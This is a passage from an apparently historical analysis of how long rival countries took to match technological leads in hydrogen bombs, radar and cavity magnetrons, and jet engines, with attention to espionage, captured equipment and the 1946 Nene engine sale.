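The nine-month figure is a poor measure of the hydrogen bomb lag because it compares an American two-stage device with a Soviet single-stage one. It happens to match the lag for bombs of several hundred kilotons. The United States tested a purely fission bomb of that size on 16 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same class, the Layer Cake, nine months later. The share of the energy that came from fusion would matter little to a commander planning to destroy a city.

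The Soviet leads are real, but they are weak evidence of overall strength. By the time the Soviet Union dropped its first fusion bomb from an aircraft, the United States had exploded several far larger ones on the ground and on barges.

### The missing idea

From 1942 to 1950 Teller pursued a design called the "classical Super". An atomic bomb would heat one part of a long cylinder of liquid fuel, and fusion would then spread through the rest. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that this would probably not work. Ulam proposed in January 1951 that an atomic bomb should compress the fuel instead, and Teller suggested using the bomb's radiation to do it. Their joint report is dated 9 March 1951, about 20 months before the Mike test.

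Soviet physicists also pursued a version of the unworkable Super design, which they called the Tube, and gave it up only around the end of 1953. They arrived at compression by radiation in March and April 1954 and tested a bomb about 20 months later.

Each country therefore took about 20 months to get from the idea to a two-stage explosion, but the Soviet Union had the idea three years after the United States. Nearly all of the 36-month lag had built up before Soviet engineers began work on a two-stage bomb. With the atomic bomb, the lag came mostly after the Soviet Union learned of the design, because it had a description of the weapon years before it had the plutonium.

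The Soviet Union was faster than the United States at turning the idea into a bomb that aircraft could carry, taking 20 months rather than 36. Zhang credits central planning and the mass mobilisation of people and money. Goncharov credits earlier work on the Layer Cake. It used a solid fusion fuel, which the Soviet government had ordered into production in 1950, whereas the United States did not start building its main plant for the fuel until May 1952. The Layer Cake had also taught Soviet theorists how to do the calculations, so they had nearly everything else they needed when they found the two-stage principle.

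### What Fuchs gave away

Klaus Fuchs, who had passed the design of the atomic bomb to Moscow, left Los Alamos in June 1946, nearly five years before Teller and Ulam wrote their report. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that Fuchs could only have misled the Soviet Union about the hydrogen bomb. They rely mainly on a secret history from 1952, in which Bethe wrote that the theoretical work of 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong.

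But Fuchs knew about one idea that turned out to be right. In May 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann applied for a patent on a new way to start the Super, in which radiation would compress a small amount of fuel. Teller pointed to this work in 1952, when he disputed Bethe's account. De Geer (2018) recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, showed sketches from the patent at a conference in 1996 and confirmed that Fuchs had passed the idea to the Soviet Union. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* dates the handover to 13 March 1948.

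Soviet intelligence therefore had a central part of the answer six years before Soviet scientists used it. One reason is that few of them were allowed to read it. The physicist Yakov Zeldovich got permission to work with the 1948 documents, but a second group of theorists under Igor Tamm, which included Sakharov, did not. Beria had the material sent to Tamm only in March 1950.

Those who did read the documents overlooked the importance of Fuchs's more complicated scheme. They thought the shock of an explosion would compress the starting fuel well enough, so they treated his scheme as a backup and never analysed it. Most of what Fuchs supplied was about the Super, and some of the best Soviet theorists spent years on the Tube. To that extent, Bethe was right that the information would mislead the Soviet Union.

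The documents did help start Soviet research. Soviet leaders took them as a sign that the United States might be making major advances, and in June 1948 they ordered the creation of Tamm's group. By October Sakharov had thought of the Layer Cake, without seeing the intelligence or Teller's similar proposal of 1946.

Some stolen information soon became public. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see American measurements of a fusion reaction. Officials would not show Tamm the documents, but they sent the figures on 27 April without naming the source. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar data on 15 April.

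Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) describes a book in which Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claim that another spy, someone at Los Alamos, gave the secret away. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in declassified Soviet records to support such a claim. This doesn't rule out a spy, but Soviet scientists were still unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle even after they had developed their own two-stage bomb. That is hard to explain if a spy had told them.

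### Could fallout have revealed the secret?

Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the United States gave the secret away by testing Mike. The explosion exposed uranium to so many neutrons that it formed very heavy elements, two of them new to science. They argue that a skilled analyst could have inferred from traces of these elements that Mike's fuel had been extremely compressed. Bethe agreed and thought Soviet scientists would have needed about three years to absorb the clue and build a bomb, though he said he could not prove it.

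This theory has two problems. First, according to *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 1991), an analyst would have needed a further clue besides evidence of intense neutron exposure. Second, Soviet scientists had very poor samples.

Soviet researchers captured debris from Mike only in March 1953, at least four months after the explosion, according to the secret report *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955). The sample had about half a microcurie of radioactivity, roughly a hundredth of what the team thought a thorough isotopic analysis needed.

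The Soviet Union carried out its first comprehensive study of fallout between March and June 1954, during American tests. Aircraft flew about 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China to collect dust, which was about a hundred times less radioactive than expected. The team could tell that the American bombs had used fusion, but concluded from the composition of the debris that they were similar to the Layer Cake. The Americans were in fact testing two-stage weapons, and the team did not recognise this even though Soviet theorists already had the two-stage principle by the time Kurchatov signed the report.

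Fallout may have been more useful to Britain. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. They had good samples because the United States collected the debris and shared it with them. Bethe was recalling the conversation nearly thirty years later, so his account is suggestive but far from conclusive.

### Independent work and a well-timed hint

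Dated documents support the case for independent Soviet work. In January 1949 Sakharov suggested using an extra atomic charge to compress the Layer Cake. This was the basic idea of a two-stage bomb, but he did not return to it for five years. A colleague, Viktor Davidenko, began urging theorists to study such designs in 1952. On 14 January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb. They expected hot gas from the atomic explosion to compress the second stage and did not yet see that radiation could do it.

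Wellerstein and Geist note that the second stage in the sketch looks like a Layer Cake. This makes independent discovery more plausible, because the Soviet designers knew that their bomb needed stronger compression and were looking for a way to achieve it. Bethe wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project followed a similar course to the American one, but it would be less remarkable if both groups had run into the same obstacle.

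Goncharov also credits news of Bravo with pointing Soviet scientists towards a two-stage design. The size of the explosion convinced them that the Americans had found an effective design for very large bombs. The Soviets had just abandoned the Tube, and they knew that a bomb like the Layer Cake could not be so powerful, so a two-stage design was the only candidate left. Goncharov has an interest in stressing Soviet originality, so he is more believable when he credits an American test.

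News of the 1952 Mike test had nearly the opposite effect. Beria believed that the Americans had tested something like the Soviet Layer Cake, and that December he ordered an all-out effort to finish it. Knowing that the Americans had succeeded was much more useful in 1954, after Soviet theorists had ruled out the alternatives, than it had been in 1952.

The success of the Layer Cake also delayed work on a two-stage bomb. After the 1953 test Sakharov promised a much more powerful single-stage version, and that November the government ordered its development. The order diverted theorists from the two-stage problem, and the government postponed the new version's test only in July 1955. In De Geer's view, Teller was too attached to the Super, just as Sakharov was to the Layer Cake.

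Information may even have flowed from the Soviet programme to the American one. Arnold Kramish, who worked on intelligence about the Soviet programme, told De Geer that he had given Ulam a report on Soviet experiments in compressing fusion fuel. Kramish believed that this report prompted Ulam's idea, but his own account is the only evidence.

### Why China overtook France

Shulman (2011) cites the intervals between the first five countries' fission tests when considering how far ahead one government might get in advanced AI. Countries tested hydrogen bombs at different intervals and in a different order.

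| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Years between the two | Years after Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |

China tested an atomic bomb more than four years after France but tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months before it. France took more than three times as long as China to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. Part of the difference may come from measuring from the first atomic test, since a country can begin work on a hydrogen bomb before then, as the Soviet Union did. Priorities may also have differed, as they did for the atomic bomb.

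The nature of the problem may explain the rest. A government can finish a plutonium plant sooner by assigning more workers and materials to it, but it cannot reliably speed up a discovery that way. Bethe described the American discovery as "a series of accidents", and after years of failure the Soviet one came within weeks. If finding the principle was the slow step, the intervals should vary a good deal between countries with similar industrial means. Five cases are too few to test this properly.

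Bethe suspected that France had been slow partly because it collected fallout on the ground and received no debris from the United States. He says that the United States gave debris only to Britain, so China received none either. He called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

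## Radar and the cavity magnetron

The idea behind radar was public decades before anyone built a useful set, whereas physicists took years to find the idea that the hydrogen bomb depended on. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes from ships or aircraft. If it sends short pulses, the delay of the echo gives the distance. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1886–87 that objects reflect radio waves. In 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer, also German, patented a device that used these reflections to detect ships, but naval authorities were not interested.

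Eight countries developed radar independently between 1934 and 1939: the United States, Britain, Germany, France, the Soviet Union, the Netherlands, Italy and Japan. Some of the earliest results came within months of each other.

| Country | Early result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A naval laboratory's pulsed set detects an aircraft a mile away | December 1934 |
| Germany | A pulsed set built by the company GEMA picks up woods 15 km away | May 1935 |
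| Britain | Robert Watson-Watt's team detects a flying boat 17 miles away | June 1935 |
| France | An obstacle detector has sea trials on the liner *Normandie* | from mid-1935 |
| Netherlands | The navy holds detection trials | 1936 |

Which country came first depends on the event chosen, as it did in the missile race. Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013), in *The Cavity Magnetron*, point out that the French engineer Henri Gutton proposed his obstacle detector in April 1934, ten months before Watson-Watt's memorandum to the British government. GEMA's engineers had also detected a steamer in June 1934, with a set that could not measure distance. Whichever event is used, the leading countries were about a year or less apart.

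The lag was short because the rivals had the same science, components and motive. Scientists had used radio pulses since the 1920s to measure the height of the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Radio companies sold the necessary tubes across borders, and GEMA's first apparatus used one from the Dutch company Philips. The threat of bombers also gave governments a reason to fund radar. The demonstration effect played little part, because each country kept its military radar secret.

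Starting research early did not guarantee a military capability. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) lists Japan among the countries where radar research was under way by the early 1930s. But the Japanese military showed little interest before war broke out in Europe, and it fell far behind.

### German sets and the British system

Germany had the more advanced equipment when the war began. According to Brow, its sets were smaller, more mobile and more accurate than Chain Home, Britain's network of coastal radar stations, because they used much shorter wavelengths. Brow also says they had a longer range, which is hard to reconcile with the figures. Freya, the German early-warning set, detected aircraft at 40 to 75 kilometres. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) gives Chain Home a range of about 240 kilometres against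 aircraft at 15,000 feet.

Britain's radar sets were cruder than Germany's, but Britain got more out of them because it joined them to a system for controlling fighters. Chain Home gave warning of approaching aircraft, and a central command under Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, decided which fighters to send up. The fighters could therefore stay on the ground until an attack was coming instead of patrolling around the clock. German radars also passed information to fighters, but no central command combined it, and each unit relied on its own sets.

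Germany had the resources to build such a system. Brow cites an index of national power that gives Germany 17 percent of the world total in 1940 and Britain 9 percent. All the radar equipment Britain installed by the end of that year cost about as much as one battleship. Brow's explanation is that Britain had a single clear purpose, to prevent a repeat of the air raids of the First World War. German planners expected quick offensives and cared less about a mainly defensive device. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) stresses that the Royal Air Force (RAF) involved civilian scientists in strategy and tactics as well as in building equipment.

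Brow puts the British advantage at about nine months in 1940, the period of the Battle of Britain. This is generous, since historians usually date the battle from July to October. The figure also measures how long Britain benefited from its system, not how long Germany would have needed to copy it. Germany turned its own radars into an effective air defence once Allied bombers began to attack, and it had less reason to do so before then. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* disputes that radar played the pivotal role in the battle. Even if that is right, Britain may still have used its radar better than Germany did.

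Neither side knew how far the other had got. Brow gives two accounts of why German reconnaissance missed the purpose of Chain Home in the late 1930s. In one, the German receivers covered only short wavelengths. In the other, they picked up the 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. Either way, the Germans were looking for a radar like their own. In 1939, a sympathetic German scientist sent British ministries a letter describing German work on radar and other weapons, but they wrongly dismissed it as disinformation.

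### What the cavity magnetron changed

Early radars used long waves because no available tube produced enough power at short ones. This was a serious problem for aircraft, which can carry only small antennas. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna:

- beam width ≈ *λ* / *D*

At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an antenna one metre wide produces a beam about 6 degrees wide. Britain's first airborne sets used a wavelength of 1.5 metres, which would have required an antenna 15 metres wide to produce the same beam. Those sets therefore sent waves in all directions, including at the ground. Echoes from the ground drowned out any target further away than the aircraft's height above the ground.

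The cavity magnetron solved this problem. It is a vacuum tube in which a magnetic field makes electrons circle inside a copper block. As the electrons pass the openings of cavities in the block, they make the cavities resonate and give off strong radio waves. The wavelength depends on the size of the cavities.

John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out their design in one afternoon in November 1939. Their first tube ran on 21 February 1940 and produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres. It was a laboratory device with joints of sealing wax and a vacuum pump that had to run constantly. Eric Megaw's team at the General Electric Company (GEC) near London turned it into a sealed, air-cooled tube that worked in pulses.

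A French invention helped improve the cavity magnetron. Gutton had found that an oxide-coated cathode (the part that gives off electrons) could survive at high power. Maurice Ponte, who managed the French research, brought samples to GEC in early May 1940, just before the German breakthrough in France, and went home without learning about the cavity magnetron. Megaw put an oxide-coated cathode into his magnetron, and by August a later version was producing pulses of about 10 kilowatts.

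### Who already had it

Others had built cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot. Arthur Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States applied for a patent on a four-cavity design in 1934, although it could use only weak magnetic fields. Soviet and Japanese engineers had built tubes about as powerful as the first one in Birmingham.

| Country | Date | Continuous power near 10 cm | What followed |
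|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1936–37 | 300 watts | Apparently no use in radar |
| Japan | April 1939 | 500 watts | An improved prototype in 1941, but no large-scale production |
| Britain | February 1940 | 400 watts | 2,000 production tubes by the end of 1941 |

The Soviet engineers, N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov, published their results in a Soviet journal in 1940. German engineers may have heard of the work earlier. Bernard Lovell, a physicist who led work on British airborne radar, told Web of Stories about a secret German report from 1943 on a captured British radar set. The report's author, an engineer at the German radio company Telefunken, wrote that the magnetron was a copy of a Russian patent.

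Germany seems to have worked on cavity magnetrons before 1939, although Redhead says it did not. Blanchard and colleagues cite German patent applications for cavity designs from 1935 and 1938. Redhead also says that the captured tube astonished the Germans, which may be true of the military even if some engineers at Telefunken knew the principle.

These countries gained little from their early start, for different reasons:

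- **Soviet Union:** According to Blanchard and colleagues, the engineers could not increase the power without burning out the cathode. This was the problem that the French cathode solved for Britain.
- **Japan:** It lacked material for permanent magnets and factories to make the tubes, according to Redhead.
- **Germany:** The report's author told Lovell in the 1970s that Hitler had ordered engineers to disregard the magnetron and carry on with the equipment they were already using.

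Britain nearly made the same choice as Germany. According to Lovell, the head of the British radar laboratory was ordered in 1940 to move all his staff to existing equipment, but his deputy persuaded him to leave a small group on the new work. These are one man's memories, and the story about Hitler is second-hand. But both governments had good reason to put existing equipment first when they expected the war to be decided soon.

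Britain also needed the device for airborne radar, so Mark Oliphant, who led the Birmingham group, had asked for about a kilowatt at 10 centimetres. Soviet engineers had a similar tube several years earlier, but Lovell presumes that nobody there had a reason to make it suitable for aircraft. A working laboratory device was therefore a poor guide to how soon a country would have radar that used it.

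### The gift to the United States

In August 1940 Winston Churchill approved a mission to offer British military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, led the mission. His colleagues showed the magnetron to American officials on 19 September and ran it at a Bell laboratory in New Jersey on 6 October.

The next day the Americans became suspicious, because an X-ray of the tube showed eight cavities but the British drawings showed six. Megaw eventually remembered that this tube, the twelfth, had a newer design and that he had forgotten to update the drawings. If the mission had brought only the documents, Bell's engineers would have copied an older version.

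Bell delivered five copies of the magnetron by 2 December, less than eleven weeks after first hearing of it. Samuel, one of the engineers who had met the British visitors in October, had patented a cavity magnetron six years earlier. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, recorded an adviser's view that the gift put the Americans two years ahead of where they had been. The adviser formed this view in the first excitement, but he chaired the American committee on short-wave radar and knew the state of the work.

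Through the gift, Britain also gained access to far larger factories. By the end of the war, American and Canadian companies had made well over a million magnetrons. Blanchard and colleagues say that the Allies' lead over German radar soon reached two or three years.

### The bomber near Rotterdam

On 2 February 1943 a British bomber carrying an H2S radar, which used a magnetron to map the ground below, crashed near Rotterdam. The explosive charge meant to destroy the set failed to go off. Germany set up a committee to respond, and Bauer (2009) uses its minutes to trace what happened next in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*.

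The committee first met on 22 February. On 17 March its members compared a German magnetron with a British one. Bauer infers from this that Telefunken had already made a complete copy. By 22 June a radar rebuilt mainly from British parts had flown at 6,000 metres. The committee expected five more sets, which used German tubes, by the end of July, and assigned two to aircraft.

Germany therefore copied the magnetron about 37 months after its first run in Birmingham but only about six weeks after the crash. Most of that time passed before German engineers had a British tube to copy and proof of what it could do.

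Making magnetrons in quantity was much harder. A company that mainly produced X-ray equipment was making ten a week in July 1943, but bombing destroyed the plant around September. Telefunken took over but could make only five a month. By February 1944 it had built at least nine test sets of Berlin, a radar half the size of H2S, but the supply of magnetrons was still extremely poor. Germany was also short of good magnets, test equipment and engineers. The Berlin radar was ready later in 1944, but by then the war had turned so far against Germany that its air force rarely used it.

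The captured set also helped Germany find bombers carrying the same radar. The committee ordered simple receivers, called Naxos, that picked up the radar's signals. By October 1943, one on a test tower could detect the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away. Building these receivers took far less industrial capacity than matching the British radar.

### Secrets that lose their value when used

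British leaders had worried about losing the magnetron in this way. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Lovell estimated that the wish to keep it secret delayed its use by six months. He calculated that Germany sank nearly a million tons of merchant shipping in that time that the new radar could have saved by helping aircraft find submarines. Lovell thought the secrecy pointless, since the Germans already knew about the magnetron. But Germany had not built the radar despite knowing the principle, and it acted within three weeks of finding one in a bomber. Secrecy probably did delay Germany, though perhaps not by enough to justify the losses at sea.

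Chaff consists of strips of metal foil that aircraft drop to fill a radar screen with false echoes. A strip works best when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so about 27 centimetres for the German sets that worked at around 54 centimetres. British scientists tested chaff in 1942, and German scientists tested their own version at about the same time. Each side held it back for fear that the other would copy it, not knowing that the other already had the idea.

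The RAF first used chaff in a raid on Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, when Germany had few bombers left in the west to use it in return. The chaff confused the German defences, and within months German bombers were dropping it over Britain. Anyone who picked up a strip could measure it and see how it worked, so the RAF could not use chaff without giving away the secret.

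## Jet engines

A jet engine is much harder to copy than a strip of chaff because its performance depends on how the metal was made as well as on the shape of the parts. A compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then rushes out the back and pushes the aircraft forward.

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930 and ran one in April 1937. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist working for the aircraft maker Heinkel, ran a test engine the same year. Historians generally treat the two inventions as independent, and von Ohain's engine had a different kind of turbine. German engineers could have read Whittle's patent, however, because Britain had not kept it secret.

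Germany flew the first jet aircraft on 27 August 1939, and Britain flew its first nearly 21 months later, on 15 May 1941. That lead had almost disappeared by the time the two countries used jets in combat. The German Me 262 began operations in the summer of 1944, and the first British squadron of Meteors went into action that July, according to Ingenium's *Hold on to your shovel, it's time to clear the snow!* Germany was short of nickel and chromium, which turbines need to withstand heat, and its engines often lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

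### Three followers, four routes

The next three countries to fly jets all had foreign help. The Soviet Union appears twice in the table because it copied German engines and later British ones.

| Follower | What it received | Result | Months from receipt to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A Whittle engine and drawings, October 1941 | First jet flight, October 1942 | 12 |
| Japan | A drawing of the German BMW 003, July 1944 | First jet flight, August 1945 | 13 |
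| Soviet Union | German engines, factories and engineers, from spring 1945 | First jet flights, April 1946 | about 12 |
| Soviet Union | British Nene engines, from December 1946 | Copies in the first production MiG-15s, about June 1948 | 18 |

Each first flight came about a year after the help arrived, but the aircraft were not equally useful. General Electric, which received the Whittle engine, already made turbochargers, whose turbines also spin in hot exhaust gas. It had its own version of the engine running within about six months. The American aircraft that used it was too slow for combat, though, and American squadrons did not receive jet fighters good enough to fight until 1945.

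An American submarine sank the boat carrying most of the German documents to Japan. A naval officer who had left the boat at Singapore flew home with a drawing of the BMW 003. Japanese engineers had already built cruder jet engines, so they could learn a great deal from the drawing. Their Ne-20 produced about 60 percent of the German engine's thrust, and the aircraft it powered, the Kikka, made only one successful flight before the war ended.

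The Soviet Union got equipment and workers from Germany as well as engine designs. Its factory in Ufa built about 1,300 copies of the Jumo 004, the engine of the Me 262, between 1946 and 1948, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-10A*. Sobolev and Khazanov's *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine* describes another plant, on the Volga, that received more than 1,000 railway wagons of German equipment. In 1947, 662 of that plant's roughly 2,500 staff were German.

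The Soviet Union did not have the German alloys, so when the Volga plant tried to get more thrust from the BMW 003, it had to make the turbine blades from a Soviet alloy. The engine could run for 100 hours at its normal thrust but for no more than 25 at the higher thrust, because the blades failed.

### The Nene sale

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy two models of Rolls-Royce jet engine, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, and the right to manufacture them. The Nene was then one of the most powerful jet engines in the world, with about 5,000 pounds of thrust. According to *Klimov* (Sukhanovsky, 2012), a biography of the Soviet engine designer Vladimir Klimov, when Soviet officials told Stalin about the plan, he asked what fool would sell his own secrets.

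Britain kept the manufacturing rights secret but sold the engines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the British government was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber, and the Air Ministry expected Rolls-Royce to stay well ahead of any buyer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviet Union might be making copies in as little as three to five years.

The supply minister told Parliament that Rolls-Royce received permission in September 1946 to sell ten Nene engines and in March 1947 to sell 15 more (Hansard, 1948). With 30 Derwents, the total came to 55 engines. Delivery was complete by January 1948, according to another answer in Hansard (1948).

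Sources disagree about when the first engines arrived. Placha Hetman (2020) writes in *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* that the first Derwents left England in March 1947 and the Nenes reached Murmansk that November. In Hansard (1953), a minister says that the sales began in December 1946, and Sukhanovsky also says that the engines had arrived by the end of that year. December 1946 is more likely, because Soviet engineers were measuring the engines early in 1947.

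| Event | Date | Months after first delivery |
|---|---|---|
| MiG-15 first flies, with a Nene | 30 December 1947 | 12 |
| Soviet copies power the first production MiG-15s | about June 1948 | 18 |
| Factories make the copy in quantity and squadrons have the MiG-15 | by October 1949 | at most 34 |

The June 1948 date comes from Smithsonian magazine's statement that the first copies went into MiG-15s 18 months after the first shipment. Sukhanovsky says production began in 1947, while Sobolev and Khazanov say the Soviet Union mastered it in 1948. The earlier date may refer to the first engines and the later one to steady output.

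Soviet production therefore began about 18 months after the first delivery, or 21 months after the first permission to sell. Bevin had expected the Soviet Union to need at least three years. Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene in October 1944, so the total lag was about 44 months, including 26 before the Soviet Union had an engine to copy.

### What the copyists found hard

Soviet engineers finished their drawings of the Nene within about two months. They used up six engines measuring the parts, analysing the materials and running long tests. Klimov forbade them to improve anything until they had learned to make an exact copy. He later joked that the copy, the RD-45, differed from the Nene only in the name on the plate.

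Even an exact copy required some redesign, because Rolls-Royce worked in inches. Soviet engineers could easily convert the lengths to millimetres, but they also had to choose new tolerances, which determine how tightly parts fit together. Too loose a fit reduced the engine's performance, and too tight a fit made parts fail.

The test pilot Stepan Mikoyan, whose uncle Artem designed the MiG-15, said the turbine blades were the hardest part. Workers at a Soviet engine factory told him that the secret workshops in Britain made the blade alloy and machined the blades. Sukhanovsky says there is no basis for the factory legend that Klimov dropped handkerchiefs at Rolls-Royce to pick up metal shavings.

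Rolls-Royce made its turbine blades from Nimonic 80, an alloy that resists creep, the slow stretching of metal under a steady load. Creep is much faster at high temperatures, and a blade that stretches can damage the turbine. Soviet metallurgists found an alloy that matched Nimonic 80's other high-temperature properties but did not resist creep.

The worst documented results were those of the RD-500, the copy of the Derwent. Placha Hetman reports that factories rejected more than 30 percent of its blade castings and that the engines rarely reached their official life of 100 hours. Each engine took about 20,000 hours of labour to build in 1947, though this fell to about 4,700 by March 1949 as workers gained practice. The RD-45 had similar problems at first.

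The copies were still useful, because an air force could fly fighters even if their engines wore out early. Klimov's team then built a larger version, the VK-1, which passed its state tests early in 1949 and had nearly 20 percent more thrust than the Nene. Engineers recalled that Klimov let them increase the airflow but not the combustion temperature. A British minister told Parliament that parts captured in Korea showed that some of the copied engines had more thrust than the original (Hansard, 1951).

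### What the sale was worth

In 1953 the British government estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in jet engines in 1946, but no more than three years ahead in this type of engine by 1949. It concluded that the sale had shortened Britain's lead by about two years. The minister who gave these figures was a Conservative attacking a Labour decision, so he had a motive to exaggerate. But another critic, Air Commodore Harvey, had told Parliament in 1950 that the sale saved the Soviet Union 10 to 12 years of research.

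The two-year estimate is more plausible, because German engineers in the Soviet Union were already developing an alternative. Their 012B had nearly the same thrust as the Nene but weighed one and a half times as much. Late in 1948 it failed a 100-hour test when a turbine blade broke in the 94th hour. Without the Nene, the Soviet Union could probably have had a heavier engine of similar thrust within a year or two of when it had its Nene copy. The MiG-15 would have been a worse aircraft, which an estimate in years does not measure.

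Some people defended the sale by arguing that it diverted Soviet designers from a better type of engine. The Nene had a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards. The German engines and most later ones had an axial compressor, which pushes air straight through several rows of blades. In 1953 the minister saw no evidence of any diversion. Sobolev and Khazanov show that the Soviet Union did drop one axial engine, the 012B, because the Nene was lighter. But other Soviet designers kept working on axial engines. In May 1954 new bombers flew over Moscow with axial engines that looked more powerful than the Avon, the advanced British engine that the United States had been trying to keep from the Soviet Union.

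### Blades that work above their melting point

Soviet squadrons were already flying copies of the Nene in 1953, when the Labour politician George Wigg told Parliament that the real secret of a jet engine was the know-how, which the Soviet Union could not get even from the engine itself. He was wrong about the Nene, but his argument fits later engines much better, mainly because of their turbine blades.

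In the Derwent, the gas reached the turbine at about 850°C. Nickel alloys melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,400°C, so a solid nickel-alloy blade could survive. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same size of engine, so designers kept raising the temperature. In a modern fighter engine the gas is at 1,600°C or more, which would melt an uncooled blade.

The blade also has to hold together while spinning. For a blade of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the shaft, turning at *ω* radians per second:

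- pull on the blade = *m* *ω*² *r*

In an engine turning 13,000 times a minute, a 200-gram blade 30 centimetres from the shaft is pulled outward with a force of about 11 tonnes. It has to withstand this for thousands of hours without stretching enough to touch the casing.

Air from the compressor keeps the blade below its melting point. It flows through narrow passages inside the blade and out through small holes, covering the surface with a film of cooler air. To make the passages, a foundry forms a ceramic core in their shape and surrounds it with wax in the shape of the blade. It coats the wax in more ceramic, melts the wax out and pours in the alloy. Once the metal is solid, chemicals dissolve the core.

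Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and creep and cracks often begin where the crystals meet. The foundry avoids these boundaries by growing the whole blade as one crystal. It draws the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up, and a spiral channel at the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. Heat treatment and a ceramic coating complete the part.

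The Soviet Union was not always behind in this work. VIAM, the Russian institute for aviation materials, says that its specialists recognised the promise of cast alloys in the 1950s and that Western countries followed five years later. By its account, cast and cooled blades in the 1960s could run 200°C hotter than blades of the best earlier Soviet alloy. Although the institute is judging its own record, its account shows that a follower with good metallurgists could keep up for a time.

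A copyist who cuts up a modern blade can measure its shape, composition and crystal structure, but not how fast the mould left the furnace, what went into the core, or how many castings the foundry threw away. The copyist has to work these out by experiment, and some mistakes show up only after hundreds of hours of running. In 1949 the Soviet government approved the VK-1 for production with a life of 100 hours, so an engine that failed early fell at most 100 hours short. An engine that should last for thousands of hours takes longer to test and is less likely to reach its target with a second-best alloy.

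Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli have argued that growing complexity made weapons in general harder to imitate, and turbine blades are a strong example.

### China's fighter engines

China's first jet engines descended from the Nene. In the 1950s the Soviet Union licensed China to build the VK-1, and Chinese factories later made other Soviet designs. Through these programmes they learned to manufacture engines but not to develop a modern one.

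China began developing the WS-10 in the second half of the 1980s and based its core on the CFM56, a Western airliner engine. From 1992 it also had the Russian AL-31F engines that came with the Su-27 fighters it bought. China therefore had many more examples to study than the 25 Nenes that Britain had sold to the Soviet Union. Even so, it did not make the WS-10 in large numbers until about 2010. Chinese media reported 266 engines for one fighter programme between 2010 and 2012.

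The United States had fighter engines of similar thrust in service by the early 1990s, which gives a backward-looking gap of almost 20 years. However, comparing engines by thrust makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is, because thrust does not measure how long an engine lasts.

China's weaker industry may explain part of the delay. The technology had probably also become harder to match, judging by a rough comparison with the Soviet Union, which had far more experience. The American F-15 entered service with a new generation of engine in 1976, and the Soviet Su-27 followed with the AL-31F in about 1985. That gap of about nine years is much longer than the 44 months for the Nene, although the Soviet Union is not known to have had an American engine to copy.

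The J-20, China's main stealth fighter, first flew in 2011 with Russian engines, years before the engine meant for it was ready. A version with Chinese engines appeared in public in 2021 (Li, 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth fighters*). China is also replacing Russian engines in other aircraft. The Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 3 December 2026 that China would exhibit its J-15T carrier fighter with new engines instead of Russian ones.

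The J-20 is meant to use the WS-15 engine, which first ran in 2006. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, gives the thrust of the best WS-10s as 32,000 to 35,000 pounds. WS-15 prototypes reportedly reached at least 36,000, and the goal is 40,000. The extra power should let the J-20 fly faster than sound for long periods without an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. The American F-22 has been able to do this since it entered service in December 2005.

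A J-20A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But when J-20As rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026, the two that observers identified as belonging to an operational brigade still had WS-10s. Newdick says it is unclear how far the WS-15 has entered service, and suggests that it may still have problems or that China may consider the latest WS-10s powerful enough. China's lag behind the F-22's engine is about 20 years if some squadrons already have the WS-15, and at least 21 years if none do.

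## Long-range missiles and satellites

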